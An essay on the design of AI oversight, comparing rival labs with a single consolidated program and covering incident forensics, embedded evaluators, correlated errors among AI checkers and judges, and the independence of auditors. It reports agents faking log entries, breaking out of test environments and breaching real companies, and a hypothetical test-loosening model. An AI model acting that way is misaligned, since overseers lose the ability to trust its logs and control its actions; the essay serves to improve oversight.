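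They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They also needed AI to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and tended to accept the attackers' account of their own behavior. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. When the safety filters on commercial models blocked its forensic work, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. An overseer in a country with one AI program might have to choose between the program's model and a foreign one.

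Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked as an experiment. These fakes were small and easy to spot, but an overseer who relies on logs has to consider that the system under review may have altered them.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back and for widening the data each time they asked. However, a developer could limit an inquiry without refusing access, by offering only two days, a few hundred transcripts chosen by its own search, and a fixed list of questions.

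### The embedded evaluators

The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised in September were supposed to have fewer of these problems, because they would stay longer and see more. By December the two companies had agreements with seven teams from six organizations:

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company hardware and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
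| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of August's risk report | Narrow scope, approval needed to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and employees only |
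| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to that, but CNA reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were still off limits. Anthropic planned three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is also a business partner, and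 Anthropic will pay for its work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) sets rules on where assessors work, whom they may talk to and how they publish. Apollo's team receives code, data and training results that bear on agreed claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information for being unfavorable.

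The dispute over these terms is mostly about evaluators' access to employees and their conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to staff matters, she said, because "they tell you what you're missing". If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued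 that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Von Arx's point fits the cases above. In June a few responders knew the useful information about the message board, and a Boeing employee could have told the FAA about MCAS in one conversation. But employees may hesitate to share what they know. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

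There were few findings by December. OpenAI's assessments had barely begun. Transluce announced its six-week review on November 13, so the review would have run until at least December 25, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027. The main result came from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

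METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. More access will not settle a question that the developer cannot answer either.

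In a consolidated program, a board with security clearances could read the full report, but the public would probably see less than it does now, because a secret program would have its own reasons to redact.

### Judging one developer by the others

Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can learn by comparing their own company with the other, and a consolidated program would remove that source of information. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), by the economist Andrei Shleifer, explains why such comparisons are so useful to a regulator.

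Shleifer considered identical firms that each have a monopoly in a separate market, such as local utilities. A firm can lower its cost per unit to c by spending R(c) on improvements, and a lower c requires more spending. The regulator wants each firm to keep improving until the last dollar spent saves only one dollar. But the regulator does not know R, so it cannot tell whether a firm with high costs is lazy or unlucky. If it covers whatever costs the firm reports, the firm has no reason to reduce them.

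His solution was to base each firm's price on the other firms' costs. Firm i may charge p, the average cost per unit of all the other firms, and receives a payment T equal to their average spending on improvements. If it sells q(p) units, its profit is:

(p − c) × q(p) + T − R(c)

The firm cannot influence p or T, so it keeps every dollar it saves. It therefore cuts costs until the last dollar spent on improvement saves one dollar, meaning −R′(c) = q(p). Because the firms are identical, they all reach the same cost, each firm's price equals its own cost, and the result is what a fully informed regulator would have chosen, without the regulator having to learn R. If three firms have costs of 10, 10 and 12, the third can charge only 10 and loses 2 on every unit, whatever reason it gives for its higher cost. With only one firm, there are no others to average, so the regulator has to take the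 firm's word or study its business in detail.

Shleifer wrote about cost, but an AI overseer faces the same difficulty with safety. In a cheating test like Gray Swan's, one developer's score depends on both how hard the tasks are and how well the developer trained its model. Other developers' scores on the same tasks help separate the two, even if the overseer does not understand how any of the developers trained their models.

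Evaluators already make comparisons like this. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results, The Decoder reported. In its Hugging Face investigation, METR noted that other companies' agents had also built improvised message boards, so the tendency is unlikely to come from something specific to OpenAI's training. An overseer of several companies could also compare the developers' own conduct, for example by asking how many days each one took to trace an intrusion and investigating the slowest.

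Shleifer recognized limits to the method. The regulator can adjust only for differences between firms that it can observe. Firms could also collude to keep their costs high. The regulator must be willing to let a firm fail, or its threat to ignore excuses will not be credible. For AI, comparing companies also cannot reveal a fault they all share.

An overseer of a single program has weaker substitutes. The same teams would have trained the program's earlier models, perhaps with the same grader, and the overseer would know little about how foreign developers had trained theirs. A merger would also leave behind the merged companies' last models. The overseer should insist on keeping working copies, because these would be the only domestic models made independently of the program. They would be useful for a year or two, until the program's models could do things the old ones couldn't attempt.

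An overseer has less need for comparisons when it has its own standard. The FAA had rules on how likely a catastrophic failure could be, so if it had known how MCAS worked, it could have judged without Airbus's help that a system that could crash the plane because of one bad sensor was unacceptable. AI overseers have no agreed standard for how often a model may cheat or escape its test environment, so for now they would need both the program's records and other developers' results.

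## Whether the checkers miss the same errors

A checker adds nothing if it misses every error the developer missed, however much access it has. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft with a triply redundant system that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts. Rival developers can likewise fail together if they share data, methods, suppliers or assumptions, and so can an overseer and the program it checks.

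### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose that two rival companies examine the same model and that each misses 40% of its flaws. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Some flaws escape both companies for the same reason, perhaps because neither runs its tests for more than an hour. Call the share of such flaws q. Each company misses any other flaw with probability r, whatever the other company does. The share of flaws that both miss is then:

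q + (1 − q) × r²

Each company still misses 40% of errors on its own, so q + (1 − q) × r = 0.4, and the value of q determines r. If q is 0.1, then r is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and the share of errors that both companies miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 0.2, or 20%.

| Shared blind spot (q) | r | Two rivals both miss | Three rivals all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 20% | 13% |
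| 0.2 | 0.25 | 25% | 21% |

Now suppose a single overseer would miss 20% of flaws. It would do worse than two rivals who share no blind spots, as well as them if q is 0.1, and better if q is 0.2. In that last case, even a hundred rivals would do no better than the overseer, because they would all miss the same 20% of flaws. In the earlier example, a developer and four rivals who each miss half the flaws let only 3% through, assuming they miss flaws independently. If all five are blind to the same tenth of the flaws, about 12% get through.

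A fairly small overlap is therefore enough to reverse the comparison, so a good deal depends on how large it is.

### Programs that strangers wrote separately

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method, called N-version programming, works as its inventors intended only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper.

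Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

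Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times if their failures had been independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one course. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. In one shared fault, students forgot that the angle between three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

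Knight and Leveson suggested that the compiler and ordinary testing might remove the slips peculiar to one programmer and leave the mistakes caused by the problem's difficulty. If so, checkers' misses will overlap most on the flaws that survive the developer's own tests, which are the ones an outside checker is there to find.

The programs were small, about 1,000 lines at most, and the two researchers did not claim the result would hold for other software. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers complained that critics had misdescribed their work. Shape of Code reports that later researchers replicated the result, although the share of common faults varied.

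In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times. The most common cause was a shortcut in geometry. Many agents computed the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

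Voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times, while groups of three that voted failed an average of 131 times. Most of the gain came from outvoting the bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. But 419 was also the number of cases in which two or more programs in each language failed together, so voting probably removed the individual errors and left the shared one in place. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful anyway, which seems fair as long as nobody multiplies the error rates as if the programs failed independently.

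### Models that different companies trained

Developers increasingly use models to test other models, and models with similar training are likely to have similar flaws. It is therefore important to know whether models from different companies make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairs of resumes and job descriptions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would have given 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, where it would have given 13%.

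Models from the same company made slightly more similar errors. On Helm, two models from one company agreed on a wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. On the Hugging Face questions, the difference was about 7 points. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models had different makers and designs. If safety flaws follow the same pattern, much of the overlap already exists, and merging the companies would add less to it than one might expect.

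Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They started from the problem that good models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they will match on 82% of questions by chance. The solution is to count only the agreement beyond chance:

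similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

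Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. They worry that people will rely more on AI checkers just as models' errors become harder to spot and more alike.

Both studies predate today's models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

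The last figure may be partly due to luck, because fifteen people guessing at random among four answers would include the right one about 99% of the time. Otherwise it seems encouraging for rivals, since one company that finds a flaw can demonstrate it to the rest without needing a majority to agree first. But that company has to be able to prove its case, which is easy if the flaw is a jailbreak that anyone can try and hard if the dispute is about what a model will do in a situation nobody has tested.

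Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between mixed and uniform groups in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of three or five programs vote. Groups of five were fully correct on 91% of problems, up from 88% for a single program. The groups achieved about 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and under 30% when every program in a group came from the same model. In this study, at least, using different models helped, although most of the theoretical benefit was still lost.

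None of these percentages can be used as a value for q. They describe exam questions and short programs, and none of these studies measured how often two developers' safety tests miss the same flaw. Models may also differ more in how they behave than in what they know, as the wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates suggests. Still, the studies give good reason to doubt that q is zero, which people tacitly assume when they count rivals.

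### One contractor and four labs

Companies that train their models separately may still buy their tests from the same supplier. Irregular, an Israeli startup, runs exercises for AI developers in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. The exercises were not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration made it possible.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organizations in this way after its prompts told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took credentials and data from it (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, one of which also shared its name with a fictional target (The Business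 Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Meta also disclosed a case. Irregular says the breaches were all part of the same issue.

It is less clear whether OpenAI belongs in this group. The Business Times includes an OpenAI breach among those in Irregular's tests but does not identify it. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays The Guardian, counts the attack on Hugging Face among them. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular connected Google's case only with Anthropic's and Meta's. OpenAI's technical report traces the Hugging Face attack to agents in OpenAI's own test environment, so that attack, at least, was probably a separate failure.

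Rivals can act as a check when one company's disclosure leads the others to search their own records, as happened at Anthropic. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response, looking for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It halted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and found all three incidents the next day, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April. *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not noticed any of the incidents until the review, and that two of the victims had not noticed either.

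By contrast, there is no report that Google or Meta found anything by searching on its own. Google learned of its case from Irregular, which says it told all the affected labs in late July. Anthropic told Irregular about its discovery on July 27, so Irregular may have passed the warning on to its other clients. Antena 3 offers another explanation, that Irregular alerted Google after learning of the Hugging Face breach. Either way, an incident at one company led to the discovery of the others' incidents.

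So the episode counts in favor of rivals, but with large qualifications. Four companies with strong incentives to find fault with each other had relied on test environments that leaked, and at least three had the same leak. For that fault q was close to one, and it stayed hidden from April until the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for it. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which its July review had either missed or come too early to catch. Google told the public nothing until The Wall Street Journal reported its case in September, and argued that no announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, noted that the public learned of the problem in stages and that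 Google came last.

An appointed overseer could have ordered all four companies to search on July 22. But the appointed tester that did exist, the UK's AI Security Institute, had its own agents start acting against real targets around July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Those agents also had open internet access. Four days is not long, but Anthropic had stopped its evaluations after two. Being a public body did not keep the institute from making much the same mistake as the companies it was testing.

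When developers share a fault, whoever finds it first knows where the others should look. Anthropic could check more than 140,000 runs in a few days because OpenAI had publicly described the kind of behavior to search for. A consolidated program would still need someone to do that second search. If it had only one set of records, controlled by the people who ran the failed test, the overseer would need its own staff and tools to search them.

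### An overseer that resembles the program

The formula also works for an overseer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program's own team misses 40% of flaws and the overseer misses 20%. If they share no blind spots, 8% of flaws get past both, and the overseer catches four out of five that the team missed. If q is 0.1, about 13% get past both. If q is 0.2, the team also misses everything the overseer misses, so 20% get past both and the overseer catches half of the team's misses.

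Shared blind spots matter when hiring overseers. Former members of the program know its systems, so they would probably find more flaws than outsiders if both started from scratch. But they would also be likely to share the program's idea of where flaws occur. Suppose the program misses 40% of flaws. An insider team misses 20%, all of them flaws the program also misses, and a less skilled outsider team misses 35%, for unrelated reasons. The insiders have the lower miss rate, but 20% of flaws would get past both them and the program, compared with 14% (0.4 × 0.35) for the outsiders.

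Hiring panels tend to make this worse. Goel and colleagues cite research by Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012) that found recruiters prefer applicants whose skills resemble their own. An overseer that chose its own staff by interview could unintentionally drift toward the program's way of thinking. Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. Knight and Leveson's students came from different backgrounds and universities and still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson traced the shared faults they described to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

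Using a program's models to audit each other is a more severe case. There is already some precedent. METR used one of OpenAI's own models to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and Anthropic's automated auditor is a version of Claude. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged another's answers, it gave models less accurate than itself higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

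Goel and colleagues found the same thing with nine judges and 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own (an average correlation of 0.84), and a weaker link remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, the Meta model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

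Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when models with the same origins are all wrong, they agree confidently and nobody receives a warning. An overseer could mistake that agreement for confirmation. If it asked a second copy of the hypothetical test-loosening model from the first section to review the first copy's work, the second copy might well accept a loosened test as a reasonable repair. A consolidated program would have only one current family of domestic models, so its overseer would run this risk whenever there was too much material for people to read.

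### Designs that reduce the overlap

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make backup systems different. They look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. An AI program could do the same for its checkers.

The Irregular case suggests the simplest rule, that the overseer should not use the program's testing contractor, test environments or grading code. This would cost money, and few firms can do the work. The rule would have been useful in July, when Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). This seems to have done no harm, because Anthropic had found the incidents before it notified Irregular, but a contractor is poorly placed to question its own assumption that an environment is sealed.

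The overseer should also write its own list of possible dangers before it reads the program's safety case. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, most of the AI agents' errors came from a few hard or ambiguous parts of their shared specification, and a safety case would be a shared specification of the same sort. Singer and Garzino Demo make a related argument about scientific discovery in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They recall that doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers for decades after an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, while a few dissenters kept the correct explanation alive. They argue that groups that share their early results too closely settle on one answer too soon. An overseer and a program could exchange their assessments once both are finished.

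When the overseer has to use AI, Gradient Institute recommends combining it with human reviewers, fixed rules and judges whose training was meaningfully different. A consolidated program could choose between foreign models and the last models of the merged companies. The old models would be safer to use, but the judges Kim and colleagues tested also marked down models more accurate than themselves, so an old judge might report many faults in a new model that were really its own errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against answers known to be correct, for each model it marks. An overseer could do this with a sample that people had graded by hand.

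The overseer should also treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, however the majority votes. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separate programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed, so nobody had to know which program was right. The drawback is false alarms. If three checkers each wrongly objected to one sound model in ten, independently of each other, at least one would object to 27% of the sound models. Staff under time pressure would soon be tempted to go back to voting.

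A second lab with its own data and grader would do more than any of these rules, much as parallel methods protected the Manhattan Project. But the studies of language models suggest that a second lab would add much less variety than its cost implied if it trained a similar model on similar data, so the program would have to require it to work differently.

Finally, a program could try to measure how far its testers' blind spots overlap with the overseer's. Someone independent of both sides could plant flaws in a set of models, as Anthropic's researchers did for their auditing game in 2025, and give the same models to the testers and the overseer separately. Suppose the testers miss 40 of 100 planted flaws and the overseer misses 20. If their misses are independent, they should both miss about eight of the same flaws. If they both miss 16, the formula gives a q of about 0.14, so about one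 flaw in seven lies in a blind spot they share. The estimate would probably be too low, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already imagined.

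## Whether the checker is free to report what it finds

A tester who finds a planted flaw can report it freely, because whoever planted it wants to know whether it was found. Reporting a real flaw delays the program, embarrasses its leaders, and may annoy the officials who decide whether the overseer keeps its post, budget and access.

### What a checker gains or loses by speaking

A rival can gain customers by exposing a competitor's fault, and it risks little because the competitor cannot fire the people who found it.

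The staff of an appointed overseer usually earn the same salary whether or not they find anything. Suppose an examiner suspects, a week before a deadline, that a new model is unsafe. If she reports it and is wrong, she has delayed the country's most important program for nothing. If she is right, the engineers fix the model and few people ever learn that she prevented an accident. If she says nothing, there may be no accident, and if there is one, she can say, usually truthfully, that the evidence was unclear at the time. Many inspectors would report it anyway out of professional pride, but relying on this places a heavy burden on them.

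Outside evaluators such as METR fall in between. They have reputations to protect, which encourages them to report honestly, but they can't do their work unless developers keep giving them access.

### Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue that organizations often rely on partisans, such as opposing lawyers, because two people with opposite goals can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator, even if the neutral investigator might seem fairer.

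In a simplified version of their model, applied to an AI program, an official must decide whether to expand an AI model's permissions, withdraw the model or leave things as they are. There may be a good reason to expand, a good reason to withdraw, both or neither. Searching for either reason takes an investigator K units of effort and turns up solid evidence with probability x. If the official sees evidence on one side only, she acts on it. If she sees none, or evidence on both sides, she leaves things as they are. She can't tell how hard anyone searched, so she can base investigators' pay only on the decision.

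Suppose that she hires one investigator to search both sides and pays a bonus w whenever the evidence leads her to change something. An investigator who searches both sides earns the bonus if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). An investigator who searches only one side earns it with probability x. The second search is therefore worth making only if:

x(1 − 2x) × w ≥ K

If each of the two searches costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of finding evidence, the bonus must be at least 8.3 for the investigator to do both. The investigator's expected pay is then 3.5 for work that costs 2. If the chance is 0.5 or more, no bonus is large enough, because a second success is too likely to cancel the first and leave the investigator with nothing. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides would also earn more by hiding the evidence for one side.

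Suppose the official hires two advocates. One earns a bonus if the official expands the model's permissions, and the other earns one if the official withdraws the model. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability x(1 − x), or 0.21 here, where x is the chance that a search succeeds. A bonus of 4.8 is enough to make each advocate search. Their expected pay is then about 1 each, so the official pays only what the two searches cost. An advocate may hide evidence that hurts their own side, but the other advocate has been looking for it.

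In a consolidated program, the people who built the model would already be highly motivated to argue for going ahead. If the only other party is a neutral board on fixed salaries, nobody has a comparable reason to search for evidence against the model. Rivals do have such a reason, and so would a second lab or a red team inside the program if its success depended on the faults it proved.

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that evidence is hard to fake and that the decision-maker can understand it, but evidence about AI models is often ambiguous. They also assume that the decision-maker wants to make the right choice, which was doubtful in the case of the aluminum tubes. A decision-maker who can check the evidence herself can pay for it directly, and one investigator will do as well as two, but only simple faults such as jailbreaks are that easy to check.

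### The Fermi reactor letter

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked it for permission to build the Enrico Fermi plant on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The plant was to be a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November.

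The AEC had a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review such plans. On June 6 the committee wrote to the AEC that not enough was known to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site, and it called for more experiments. The AEC did not publish the letter. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who opposed the permit, told members of Congress about it. The AEC then offered the letter to the congressional committee that supervised it, on condition that it stay confidential. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, refused the condition and alerted the governor of Michigan. In August the AEC issued a construction permit anyway, but required the companies to resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor.

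The committee had expertise and access, and it gave its honest opinion. But it reported only to the agency that wanted the plant, so the agency could decide who else would hear that opinion. The public learned of the letter because one commissioner went against the rest of the commission.

Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. The act required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and made its reports public, except for secret material. It also limited the industry's liability for accidents, so Congress was promoting nuclear power while strengthening the check. Labor unions challenged the Fermi permit in court, and the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the core melted, but nobody was hurt. The committee had said only that too little was known and had not predicted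 that failure, so the accident doesn't show that the committee had been right.

The AEC still had a conflict of interest after the committee's reports became public. In hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified to doubts about the emergency cooling systems of ordinary reactors, doubts that its managers had played down. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another body. Making the committee's reports public had taken about a year, while separating the regulator from the promoter took 18 years. If Congress put an AI program and its overseer in one department, it would repeat the arrangement it ended in 1974.

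### The Pentagon's test office

The Defense Department both buys weapons and judges whether they work. In 1983 Congress, worried that the armed services judged their own projects too generously, created an office to oversee realistic tests of new weapons. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent. The director sends an annual report to the defense secretary and Congress at the same time, so the secretary can add comments but cannot hold the report back. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests.

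The office has used this freedom. For years it reported that the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship was unlikely to survive serious combat, while the Navy kept buying the ships. A rival contractor would have had reason to make the same criticism but would have lacked the test data.

In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from more than 90 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called much of its work redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. The office had recently decided to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, and some news reports connected the two events. Hegseth's stated reason may have been the real one, since the services have their own testers and program managers had long complained that the office slowed them down.

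Whatever the motive, the cut was possible because Congress had protected the director's report without setting a minimum staff. The director can still write what he likes, but his office has about half as many people to investigate. An AI program's overseer would be easier to weaken this way, because a model may be obsolete within months, and the program might train and deploy several more before Congress restored the budget.

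### The inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal agencies, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general could lead the internal audit team of a government AI project. A 1978 law requires inspectors general to report to both the head of their agency and Congress. The president can remove them but must give Congress 30 days' notice, which since 2022 has had to include detailed reasons for each dismissal.

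On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments, without notifying Congress. The emails dismissing them cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight, because the president could give Congress notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

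The ruling shows how little the law protected inspectors general. The law guaranteed a thirty-day delay and an explanation, but the president skipped both and still got what he wanted. The delay would have been useful because an inspector general who knows that dismissal is coming can send unfinished findings to Congress. A month could be even more useful to an overseer of an AI program if a training run was about to start.

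The dismissals also make it harder to trust the inspectors who remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a serious flaw and an overseer finds 80% of serious flaws. If the overseer reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If fear leads it to suppress half of what it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 6%. Readers can't tell which kind of overseer wrote the report, so even honest reports lose some of their value.

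### Who the accord's auditors answer to

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, agreed to four layers of control. Accounts differ on whether they promised outside auditors or embedded evaluators. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether each company's controls work as intended. None of the four layers requires the auditor to work inside the company or have continuing access. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic come from separate promises.

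The other layers are internal controls on the models, a team that checks those controls, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The government has no part in choosing the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. According to CNA, each company hires its own auditor, so presumably each company also pays it.

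The companies will also set the standards, and the accord commits them to meet regularly to do so. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The companies are supposed to hire their auditors by December 31 but have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standards to audit against for a month. The accord is voluntary, so none of this is enforceable (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

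Companies already choose and pay their financial auditors. In the United States, the audit committee of a public company's board has the duty to "hire, compensate, and oversee" the outside auditor, according to CAQ's *External Auditor Assessment Tool* (2025), a guide from an accounting industry group. Congress gave these committees the job in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The accord's board committee resembles an audit committee, but the accord lacks the other safeguards Congress put in place, which are a public board that inspects auditors and can punish them, restrictions on the consulting they can sell to clients, and a requirement that companies publish the auditor's opinion.

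A board committee is only as independent as its board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the directors. Reporting to a board is still better than reporting to the managers whose work is being checked. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) bases the independence of internal audit on a direct reporting line to the board.

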